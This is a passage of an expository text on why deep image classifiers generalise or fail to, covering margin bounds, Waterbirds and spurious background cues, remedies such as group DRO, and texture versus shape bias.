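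Bartlett and colleagues then divided each training image's margin by $C\|X\|_2/n$ to get a normalised margin. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins were similar in both cases, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. Normalised margins could therefore be used to distinguish the two cases, while Rademacher complexity could not. The normalised margins were also far larger on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10.

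The comparison is less convincing across data sets. A network trained on the true labels of CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, had normalised margins about as small as one trained on random labels for CIFAR-10. Its test error was large, but learning 100 real categories imperfectly is very different from memorising random labels. Bounds of this kind also usually exceed 100% error for realistic networks, in which case they guarantee nothing, though they may still be useful for ranking networks.

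### Predicting the gap from margins

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, dropped the guarantee and tried to predict the gap between training and test accuracy directly. Instead of the lead in scores, they estimated the distance to the nearest point where two categories tie:

$$distance \approx \frac{s_y - s_k}{\|\nabla s_y - \nabla s_k\|_2}$$

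Here $k$ is the strongest rival category, and the denominator is how fast the lead shrinks when the input moves in the most damaging direction. If cat leads dog by 1.0 and the lead can fall by 4 per unit of movement, the distance is about 0.25. Multiplying all scores by ten gives 10/40, so the distance stays the same. When measured on the pixels, this distance estimates the input margin, the smallest change to the image that changes the answer. Jiang and colleagues also measured it on the features of three hidden layers. Since features can be rescaled too, they divided each distance by the spread of that layer's features.

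Five statistics from each of four layers, such as the median and the quartiles, gave 20 numbers for each network. A linear formula fitted to their logarithms predicted the gap. The researchers measured the fit by adjusted $R^2$, which penalises the use of many numbers. It was 0.94 for 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 0.87 for 216 residual networks (a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers) on the same images, and 0.97 for 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. Bartlett and colleagues' normalised output margins reached only about 0.72 for the convolutional networks.

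These figures are impressive, but the formula needs a pool of similar networks whose gaps are already known. The pool also made the task easier, because some of the CIFAR-10 networks had trained with 20% wrong labels and others had such strong weight decay that they did not fit their training images well.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures, none of them fitted to known generalisation gaps. The main experiment used 2,187 combinations of seven settings, such as depth, width and dropout. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so that a measure could not predict the gap just by tracking differences in training loss.

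They scored each measure by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly by gap minus the share it ranks wrongly. They also computed conditional mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much the measure helps to guess which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known.

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs ranked correctly | Conditional mutual information |
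|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% | 0.036 |
| Inverse of the raw score margin | 0.124 | 56% | 0.005 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.024 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 74% | 0.054 |
| True gap plus a little random noise | 0.714 | 86% | 0.164 |

(The percentages follow from τ if there are no ties. Path norm adds up products of weights along every route from pixels to scores. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights is enough to spoil the training accuracy. The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.)

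The spectral bound, a close relative of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. It did worst on depth, with a $\tau$ of −0.908 among networks that differed only in that setting. The raw margin did well on depth (0.758) but badly on dropout (−0.593). Stopping all the networks at the same training loss may have lowered the margin's scores, because it leaves less room for margins to differ. Even a respectable $\tau$ can be misleading, since a measure that captured only depth would score 0.362, almost the same as path norm. When the researchers varied one setting at a time and averaged the results, the depth-only measure dropped to 0.11, while path norm still scored 0.311.

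Averaging results across experimental conditions can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures across many conditions. For each measure, there was at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe a contest in which each entry was a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. Nearly all the networks fitted their training images, but networks of the same design could differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy. The organisers chose the winners using four hidden tasks, with images of flowers, pets, clothing and the CIFAR-10 categories. The score was conditional mutual information, which ignores direction, so a measure that reliably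 gives smaller numbers for larger gaps also scores well. This is why the spectral bound has the second-highest value among the four real measures in the table.

The contest networks became a standard test for later margin measures. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) found that ordinary input margins often failed to predict generalisation. It also found that margins measured only along a restricted set of directions predicted it very well on the contest tasks, without using hidden layers. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that ordinary input margins do predict generalisation when the networks differ only in width, so success on one narrow family of networks is weak evidence for a measure.

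### The objection to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that the method behind these bounds is at fault. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images $n$ increased, the test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but two margin bounds, including Bartlett and colleagues', grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With 16 times as many images, the error falls to less than a third while the bounds become more than six times as large. The bounds grow because the weights grow with the training set, which more than offsets the division by $n$. The problem was smaller when each training step used more images.

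Uniform convergence means that training error and risk are close for all classifiers in a set at the same time:

$$\max_{f \in F} |R_P[f] - R_S[f]| \le \epsilon$$

Theorists ask for a bound that holds for every classifier in $F$ at once because training picks $f$ using the sample $S$ itself. Nagarajan and Kolter show that such a bound can fail to explain generalisation even when $F$ contains only the classifiers that training actually produces.

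In their simplest example, each input has a signal part, which determines the label, and a noise part of $D$ random numbers. The classifier takes a weighted sum of all these numbers. Training sets the weights to the sum of the $n$ training examples, with a minus sign for examples from one of the two categories. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D$ is 10,000 times $n$, this standard deviation is 0.32, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

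The weights include each training example's own noise, so on a training example the noise adds about 32 and the total is 36. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the totals become 4 − 32 = −28 and the classifier gets all of them wrong. This altered sample was as likely to occur as the original. Uniform convergence has to cover the pairing of this classifier with this sample, where the risk is almost 0 and the error on the sample is 1, so $\epsilon$ must be nearly 1. Leaving a few unlucky samples out of the guarantee does not avoid this, because the same samples must be left out for every classifier and each classifier has a different bad sample.

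They found the same effect in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when the researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They attribute this to a boundary between the categories that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. New points rarely land in these distortions, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

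The proof covers constructed examples, and it is a conjecture that image classifiers behave the same way. The proof also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter concede that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) reply that one can apply the method to a stand-in for the trained classifier. In the example above, one could delete the noise weights, prove a bound for the simple classifier that remains, and show separately that the deleted weights rarely change an answer. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, 2021) consider only predictors that fit the training data exactly. This excludes the damaging pairing, since the classifier gets the altered sample wrong.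 Their guarantee explains good generalisation despite a perfect fit, but they prove it for linear regression on normally distributed data, which is very unlike photographs. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) does without uniform convergence and shows that the largest possible margin can guarantee good generalisation where a merely large one does not. The objection therefore rules out one way of proving a guarantee, and the alternatives so far cover only simple settings.

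### Margins as predictors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on a reliable margin measure. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle calls many generalisation measures fragile, tests the inverse margin among others. On its fragility scale, the number of weights scores 0 and the inverse margin about 0.2. Some measures related to sharpness score more than twice that, and others score lower. Sharpness did best in the 2019 comparison, so a measure can rank well on average and still be fragile.

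*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives the margin a more modest role, relating it to how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the network's answer changes. If the scores change approximately linearly, a larger score margin guarantees a longer distance. This result concerns the region around one image and does not show whether new photographs fall within it.

Two other papers tested margins on images from different sources. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) studied detectors of doctored photographs on 20 groups of images. Margins in the first and last layers correlated clearly with the generalisation gap, but those in the layers between did not. In the 2018 study, by contrast, hidden layers had been essential. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) evaluated margin measures separately on gaps with and without a distribution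 shift.

That separation is necessary because the margin bounds assume no shift. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem requires training and test images to be independent draws from one distribution. In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, suppose the classifier gives "cow" a score of 3 and "camel" a score of −3 whenever it detects grass, and the reverse when it detects sand. All the training images then have a margin of 6. With enough images, the bound could correctly guarantee a low error on further photographs from the same source. A cow on a beach has a margin of −6, and the bound does not apply to it. Favouring large margins can even lead the classifier to rely on the background instead of the animal when the background is the easier cue.

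## Waterbirds: classifiers that read the background instead of the bird

Cows on beaches do cause such errors. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third cow, also by the sea, the closest label was "mammal".

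Three photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues turned to camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. A trap stays in one place, so all its photographs share a background. Each place has its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to associate a particular bush with the label "coyote", if coyotes usually appear there. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 13,553 images from ten places in the American Southwest. They then tested it on photographs taken at those places on other days, and on photographs from nine new places.

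The network misidentified 19.1% of the animals at familiar places and 41.0% at new ones. Cropping every photograph to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at new places was still more than double. The background is therefore probably not the only cause. A new place also has different lighting and often a different type of camera, and a crop still includes some of the surroundings. Training on all the photographs from the ten familiar places, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped images from new places only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

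Researchers still use these photographs. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with camera-trap images from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

### Composing the Waterbirds images

To measure the effect of the background alone, one has to change the background and keep the animal the same. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

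In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other one. This gives four groups:

| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

(Sagawa and colleagues give the 56 and the total of 4,795. The other three numbers follow from the percentages.)

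In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training images. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. This low accuracy barely affects the average because the smallest group has only 1.2% of the weight.

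Sagawa and colleagues found a larger gap on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Nobody designed these pictures to contain a spurious correlation, so the problem also occurs outside artificial datasets like Waterbirds.

### Simplicity bias

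The bird and the background are both visible in every image, and the bird is the better guide to the label. One explanation for networks' use of the background is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this idea precise with artificial data in which each cue is a single number. They measured a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the cue allows. If all examples of one category lie above 0.1 and all examples of the other lie below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two categories alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four.

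In one of Shah and colleagues' data sets, each example had one simple cue and 49 banded ones, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out which cues the networks used, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 banded cues made no difference.

They got the same result with images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every car came with a zero and every truck with a one, and the networks used only the digit. In artificial data, the researchers made the simple cue uninformative in 10% of the examples, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it instead of the banded cues, which predicted the label perfectly. Averaging the answers of several networks did not solve the problem.

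The background is probably the simpler cue in Waterbirds, because a lake differs from a forest in overall colour, while a gull differs from a crow in details of shape. But it is hard to count the pieces of the decision boundary needed to recognise a real lake. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers demonstrated the extreme form of simplicity bias on partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature.

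### Why the largest margin uses the background

A second explanation does not need a measure of simplicity. Once a linear classifier gets every training image right, further training with the logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss for two categories) moves its weights towards the direction with the largest margin. This is the direction of the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. Those weights can give the background some influence even when the object alone would be enough to get every training image right.

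In an invented example, 95 of 100 training images have the usual background and 5 have the opposite one. A classifier adds up weighted cues, and its answer is correct if the total is positive. The object cue is 1 for every image. The background cue is 2 for images with the usual background and −2 for the others. Each image also has a private cue of size 10 that is zero for all other images. It represents accidental details, such as a particular twig, that allow the classifier to memorise the image.

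Let $w_o$ be the weight on the object, $w_b$ the weight on the background and $u_i$ the weight on image $i$'s private coordinate. Training has to satisfy

$$w_o + 2w_b + 10u_i \ge 1 \quad \text{(usual)} \qquad w_o - 2w_b + 10u_i \ge 1 \quad \text{(unusual)}$$

with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In the solution every margin is exactly 1, so each $u_i$ makes up whatever the two shared cues leave missing. Substituting this and minimising gives two equations:

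$$2w_o + 1.8w_b = 1 \qquad 1.8w_o + 5w_b = 1.8$$

The solution is about 0.26 for the object and 0.27 for the background. A new image has its own accidental details, for which the classifier has no weight, so only the shared cues count:

| Training images | Object weight | Background weight | Score of new usual image | Score of new unusual image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 usual, 5 unusual | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.79 | −0.27 |
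| 50 usual, 50 unusual | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 95 usual and 5 unusual training images, the classifier gets new unusual images wrong although its training error is zero. A weight of 1 on the object and 0 on everything else would also give every training image a margin of 1, and it would classify all new images correctly. But its squared weights add up to 1, compared with 0.26 for the solution above. Training favours the smaller sum, so the classifier uses the background for the 95 usual images and memorises the other five. With 50 images of each kind, the background indicates the wrong class as often as the right one, and its weight falls to zero.

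*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a general version of this argument. Among classifiers that ignore the background, it compares the smallest weights that fit the rare group with the smallest that fit all the images. When the ratio of the first to the second is close to 0, the largest-margin classifier must put a large weight on the background, and when it is close to 1, that weight must be small. In the illustration, the lengths are 0.22 and 0.71, a ratio of 0.31. With 50 images in each group, it is 0.82. Puli and colleagues also argued in 2023 that large margins lead to shortcuts even when the object perfectly predicts the label.

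Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happens in real networks. Their ordinary network classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training, but did much worse on new images. When they used very strong weight decay, which makes memorising harder, worst-group accuracy dropped to 35.7% even on the training images and to 21.3% on the test images. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, so its reliance on the background also caused errors in training.

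The two explanations are not fully consistent. Shah and colleagues note that the largest-margin boundary in their data would use all the cues, but the networks did not learn it. The margin argument is exact for linear classifiers and for the last layer of a network whose features no longer change. Simplicity bias may describe which features the earlier layers learn.

The strength of the correlation also matters. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a program to find buses and trucks in street scenes and varied the share of white trucks. Raising this share from 75% to 90% increased the score for trucks by 4.2% on test images with the same bias but reduced it by 21% on unbiased ones.

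### Remedies that use group labels

The most direct remedy is to train for the worst group instead of the average. Group-robust optimisation, usually called group DRO, chooses the weights $w$ that minimise the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_w \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} loss(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, the procedure keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and multiplies each training step by that weight. The procedure requires both a background label and a bird label for every training image.

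Sagawa and colleagues found that the new objective was not enough by itself. If a network fits every training image, its loss is near zero in every group, which leaves nothing to improve. With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on CelebA it stayed at 41.1%. With strong weight decay, it reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. They then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

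Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. On CelebA, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups, and group DRO trained on them still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four.

Reweighting needs the same labels but is simpler. It minimises the average loss after giving each group a weight inversely proportional to its size, or equivalently draws training images from each group equally often. In Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, with settings chosen on group-labelled validation images, worst-group accuracy was as follows, in percent:

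| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Reweighting also works only if the network does not fit every training image. In the illustration above, counting each of the five unusual images 19 times changes nothing, because the conditions on the margins remain the same. Discarding 90 of the usual images reduces the background weight to zero. New images from both groups then score 0.09, which is only just correct, because with so few images left the object gets little weight.

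Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps all the features of an ordinary trained network and refits only the last layer, on a smaller set of images in which the background does not predict the label. Only this smaller set needs group labels. The method works if the network already computes good features for the bird and the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

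Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared several methods using the same type of network, a ResNet-50 that had first learned ImageNet. The numbers are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | for all training images | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | for the retraining images | 92.2 | 89.9 |
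| Just Train Twice | for validation images | 80.6 | 49.8 |
| ShortcutProbe | none | 85.6 | 82.4 |

Last-layer retraining did best here, but its success depends on the earlier training. In another experiment, Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Last-layer retraining reached only 43.6%, probably because the network had never learned good features for the animals.

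Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train one network to recognise the bird and use background labels to train another to recognise the background. For each network, they compute a heatmap showing which parts of the image raise its score. The loss penalises overlap between the two heatmaps. The best version reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for group DRO, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

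Waterbirds results are hard to compare across studies. Ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% in Alavi's experiments but 23.7% in those of Medina and colleagues, who changed the proportions of the groups. A remedy should therefore be compared with the ordinarily trained network from the same study.

### Remedies without group labels

People can only label a shortcut they have noticed, so several methods try to infer the groups instead. Just Train Twice briefly trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one, showing it the images on which the first had a high loss more often. If the first network relied on the background, these should mostly be birds on the wrong background. Learning from Failure is similar, but trains its two networks at the same time and deliberately biases one of them.

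Neither method needs group labels for the training images, but researchers may still use group labels to choose the settings. Just Train Twice improved on ordinary training by 6.5 points on Waterbirds when Alavi chose settings using group-labelled validation images. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained all networks from scratch and chose settings without any group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 32.2% with ordinary training, 32.9% with Just Train Twice, 28.9% with Learning from Failure and 31.6% with last-layer retraining on images balanced only by type of bird.

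There is also a limit in principle because, as Alavi notes, the training images alone are not enough to determine which cue is reliable. A high loss shows that an image is an exception to the network's rule, but not whether the rule is a shortcut. The loss could also be high because the image is blurred or mislabelled.

Margin control, associated with Puli and colleagues, changes the loss instead of the data. The new loss favours equal margins over ever larger ones, and training needs no group labels. If the classifier in the illustration had no private coordinates, a usual image would have a margin of $w_o + 2w_b$ and an unusual one a margin of $w_o - 2w_b$. These are equal only if the background weight is zero. But with private coordinates, all the training margins were already equal to 1 and the shortcut remained. Equalising margins therefore helps only if the network cannot do it by memorising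 the exceptions.

### Generative classifiers

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of each label given the image. They can stop learning about the bird once the background gives the right answer for most images, because the loss on those images is then close to zero. A generative classifier learns the reverse, how probable an image $x$ is given a label $y$, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label:

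$$answer = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li and colleagues used diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove random noise from images of a given category. To classify a photograph, they added noise to it and had the model estimate that noise, once with the label "waterbird" and once with the label "landbird". They repeated this with different noise and chose the label with the lower average error. Training requires the model to account for every part of the image, including the bird.

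They tested this on five collections. Waterbirds and CelebA have rare groups, and so does a collection of online comments, the only one without images. The tissue slides come from a new hospital. The satellite photographs are from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst region. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "shifted" means the worst group or the new source:

| Collection | Ordinary training, same distribution | Ordinary training, shifted | Best other discriminative method, shifted | Generative, same distribution | Generative, shifted |
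|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite photographs | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five shifted tests, without group labels. Its gain on Waterbirds was very large, but on CelebA it beat last-layer retraining with balanced categories by only half a point. On the comments it lost more than ten points of ordinary accuracy. Its 79.4% on Waterbirds is also lower than group DRO achieves with a pretrained network and group labels, although the two results are not directly comparable.

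On Waterbirds and the satellite photographs, the generative classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as the discriminative ones, so they have no effective robustness there. On CelebA and the comments, they lie above the line. Model size could also explain the generative classifiers' results, because the diffusion model has 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger discriminative networks on Waterbirds, but these did no better. For the comments, they compared generative and discriminative models of the same design and size, and worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative model and 35.7% for the discriminative one.

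Li and colleagues also used simulated data to find out when the generative approach should work. It did better when the object cue was very consistent within each category. When they made that cue four times as variable, a simple generative classifier did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. A more immediate problem is the amount of computation, because the model has to process each photograph many times for every category, which they call impractical at present.

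### When only some shortcuts are known

Another remedy is to edit the training images so that a known shortcut no longer predicts the label, for instance by giving each bird a random background. Real photographs usually contain more than one shortcut, however, and Alavi studies what happens when the edits deal with only some of them.

In his simplified model, each cue agrees with the label with some probability $q$, and its influence on the decision is $\ln(q/(1-q))$. The object counts towards the correct answer. A shortcut counts towards the correct answer if it agrees with the label in that image, and against it otherwise. A shortcut that the edits have randomised has no influence.

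Suppose the object indicates the right class 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 85% (these numbers are invented). Their influences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.73 = 0.99, and the answer is correct. If an engineer removes the watermark shortcut, the total falls to −0.75 and the classifier gets these images wrong, because the watermark no longer offsets the background. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Removing the watermark shortcut still improves the worst case, in which both shortcuts mislead, from −2.48 to −0.75.

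Removing the background shortcut instead would have been enough to make every group correct, because the object's 2.20 outweighs the watermark's 1.73. In this model, it is best to remove the strongest shortcut first, and one can stop when the object outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark that matched the label in 90% of training images. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both. The losses on the other images were small because the pretrained network recognised the birds well. In the experiment with cats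 and dogs, where every shortcut was a stronger cue than the animal, removing one shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in the groups where it had been compensating for another.

An automatic editor may also change the bird along with the background, and a second program, the validator, has to reject such images. Any it misses have labels that no longer fit the bird. In the invented example with only the background randomised, the classifier tolerates wrong labels in up to 6% of the edited images. With both shortcuts randomised it tolerates 50%, because it has no shortcut left to rely on when the object becomes less reliable.

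Alavi's formula predicted that the network would tolerate mistakes in 10% of the edits, but when only the background was randomised, mistakes in 5% reduced the real network's worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. He later lowered the predicted tolerance to 3% to account for only about a fifth of the birds being waterbirds. He derived this correction after seeing the result, so it still needs an independent test.

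Alavi's full method also looks for unknown shortcuts by comparing images that the network gets wrong with images that it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into suggestions such as "forest background". Worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% when the method could choose from a list of exact edits prepared for the ordinary Waterbirds images, but only 80.0% when an image generator had to make the edits. Ordinary training reached 74.1%. The method had correctly identified the background as the shortcut, but across the test collections only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed it. On CelebA it identified sex as the shortcut, but the generated edits left worst-group accuracy at 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of ordinary training.

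## A cat with elephant skin: whether networks recognise texture or shape

A classifier that ignores the background can still use different cues from the object itself, such as its shape or texture. Ordinary photographs of an elephant show both its characteristic outline and its characteristic skin, so a high test score doesn't reveal which of them a network uses. Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

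### The cue-conflict experiment

They began by removing texture from photographs of objects, either by filling the outline with black or by keeping only the edges. Networks did much worse than people on these pictures. But a black silhouette looks unlike anything in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, regardless of whether networks normally rely on texture or shape.

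The researchers therefore made images that look more like photographs, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. A program adjusts an image's pixels until its layout features match those of the first picture and its texture features, which record which small patterns occur together regardless of position, match those of the second. In one image, a cat was repainted with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat. For the repainted cat, its top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three.

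The experiment used 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and the textures from 48 other pictures. For objects with no distinctive surface, the texture picture showed many of them together, such as bottles side by side. All four networks classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

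The study had nine experiments and 97 observers in total. Ten of them saw the cue-conflict images with neutral instructions, which said that there was no right or wrong answer. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

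$$shape\ bias = \frac{n_{shape}}{n_{shape} + n_{texture}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. A network that names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and something else in 20 has a shape bias of 25%. So does a network that names the shape in 1, the texture in 3 and something else in 96. This matters because many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues note. The texture bias was also weaker when they instead made the images by cutting a piece of texture into the outline of an object.

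### Stylized-ImageNet

One possible reason for the texture bias is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A BagNet is a network that collects evidence from small patches of an image but cannot use their arrangement. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, it reaches a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet.

To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting collection, Stylized-ImageNet, the surface of an object has no relation to its label, but the outline mostly survives. They used a different style-transfer program from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by being used to one program's output. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent:

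| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | BagNet, 9-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 92.9 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 79.0 | 10.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet | 82.6 | 10.9 |

The BagNet's collapse suggests that small patches are no longer enough to identify the category. ResNet-50 could still learn the task, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The ordinary network's texture bias therefore comes from its training images, since the same design can learn to use shape.

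The stylised network reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them. This is a little less surprising given that the researchers had started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

Elephant skin is part of the elephant, unlike the grass behind a cow, but noise, rain or snow can destroy the fine detail of a picture and leave the outline visible. A network that uses shape should therefore cope better with such pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with several distortions, including noise and reduced contrast. The stylised network was less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images but more accurate on all the distorted ones except blurred images, although it had never trained on those distortions. The researchers suggest that the network had come to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes, because paintings contain a lot of fine detail.

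### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. In a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, the "texture" includes contours of chairs. Second, style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers much more of the picture than the object does. This favours texture because a convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have pushed them towards shape.

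Burgert and colleagues also object to the question itself. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" favours texture when texture and shape conflict, but it may not need texture to recognise an ordinary elephant. To measure this need, which they call reliance, they remove one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and record how much accuracy remains.

They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape but leaves parts of the object intact. A 6-by-6 grid breaks up the parts too, and so disrupts local shape. A bilateral filter smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, which reduces texture. Converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The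 table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
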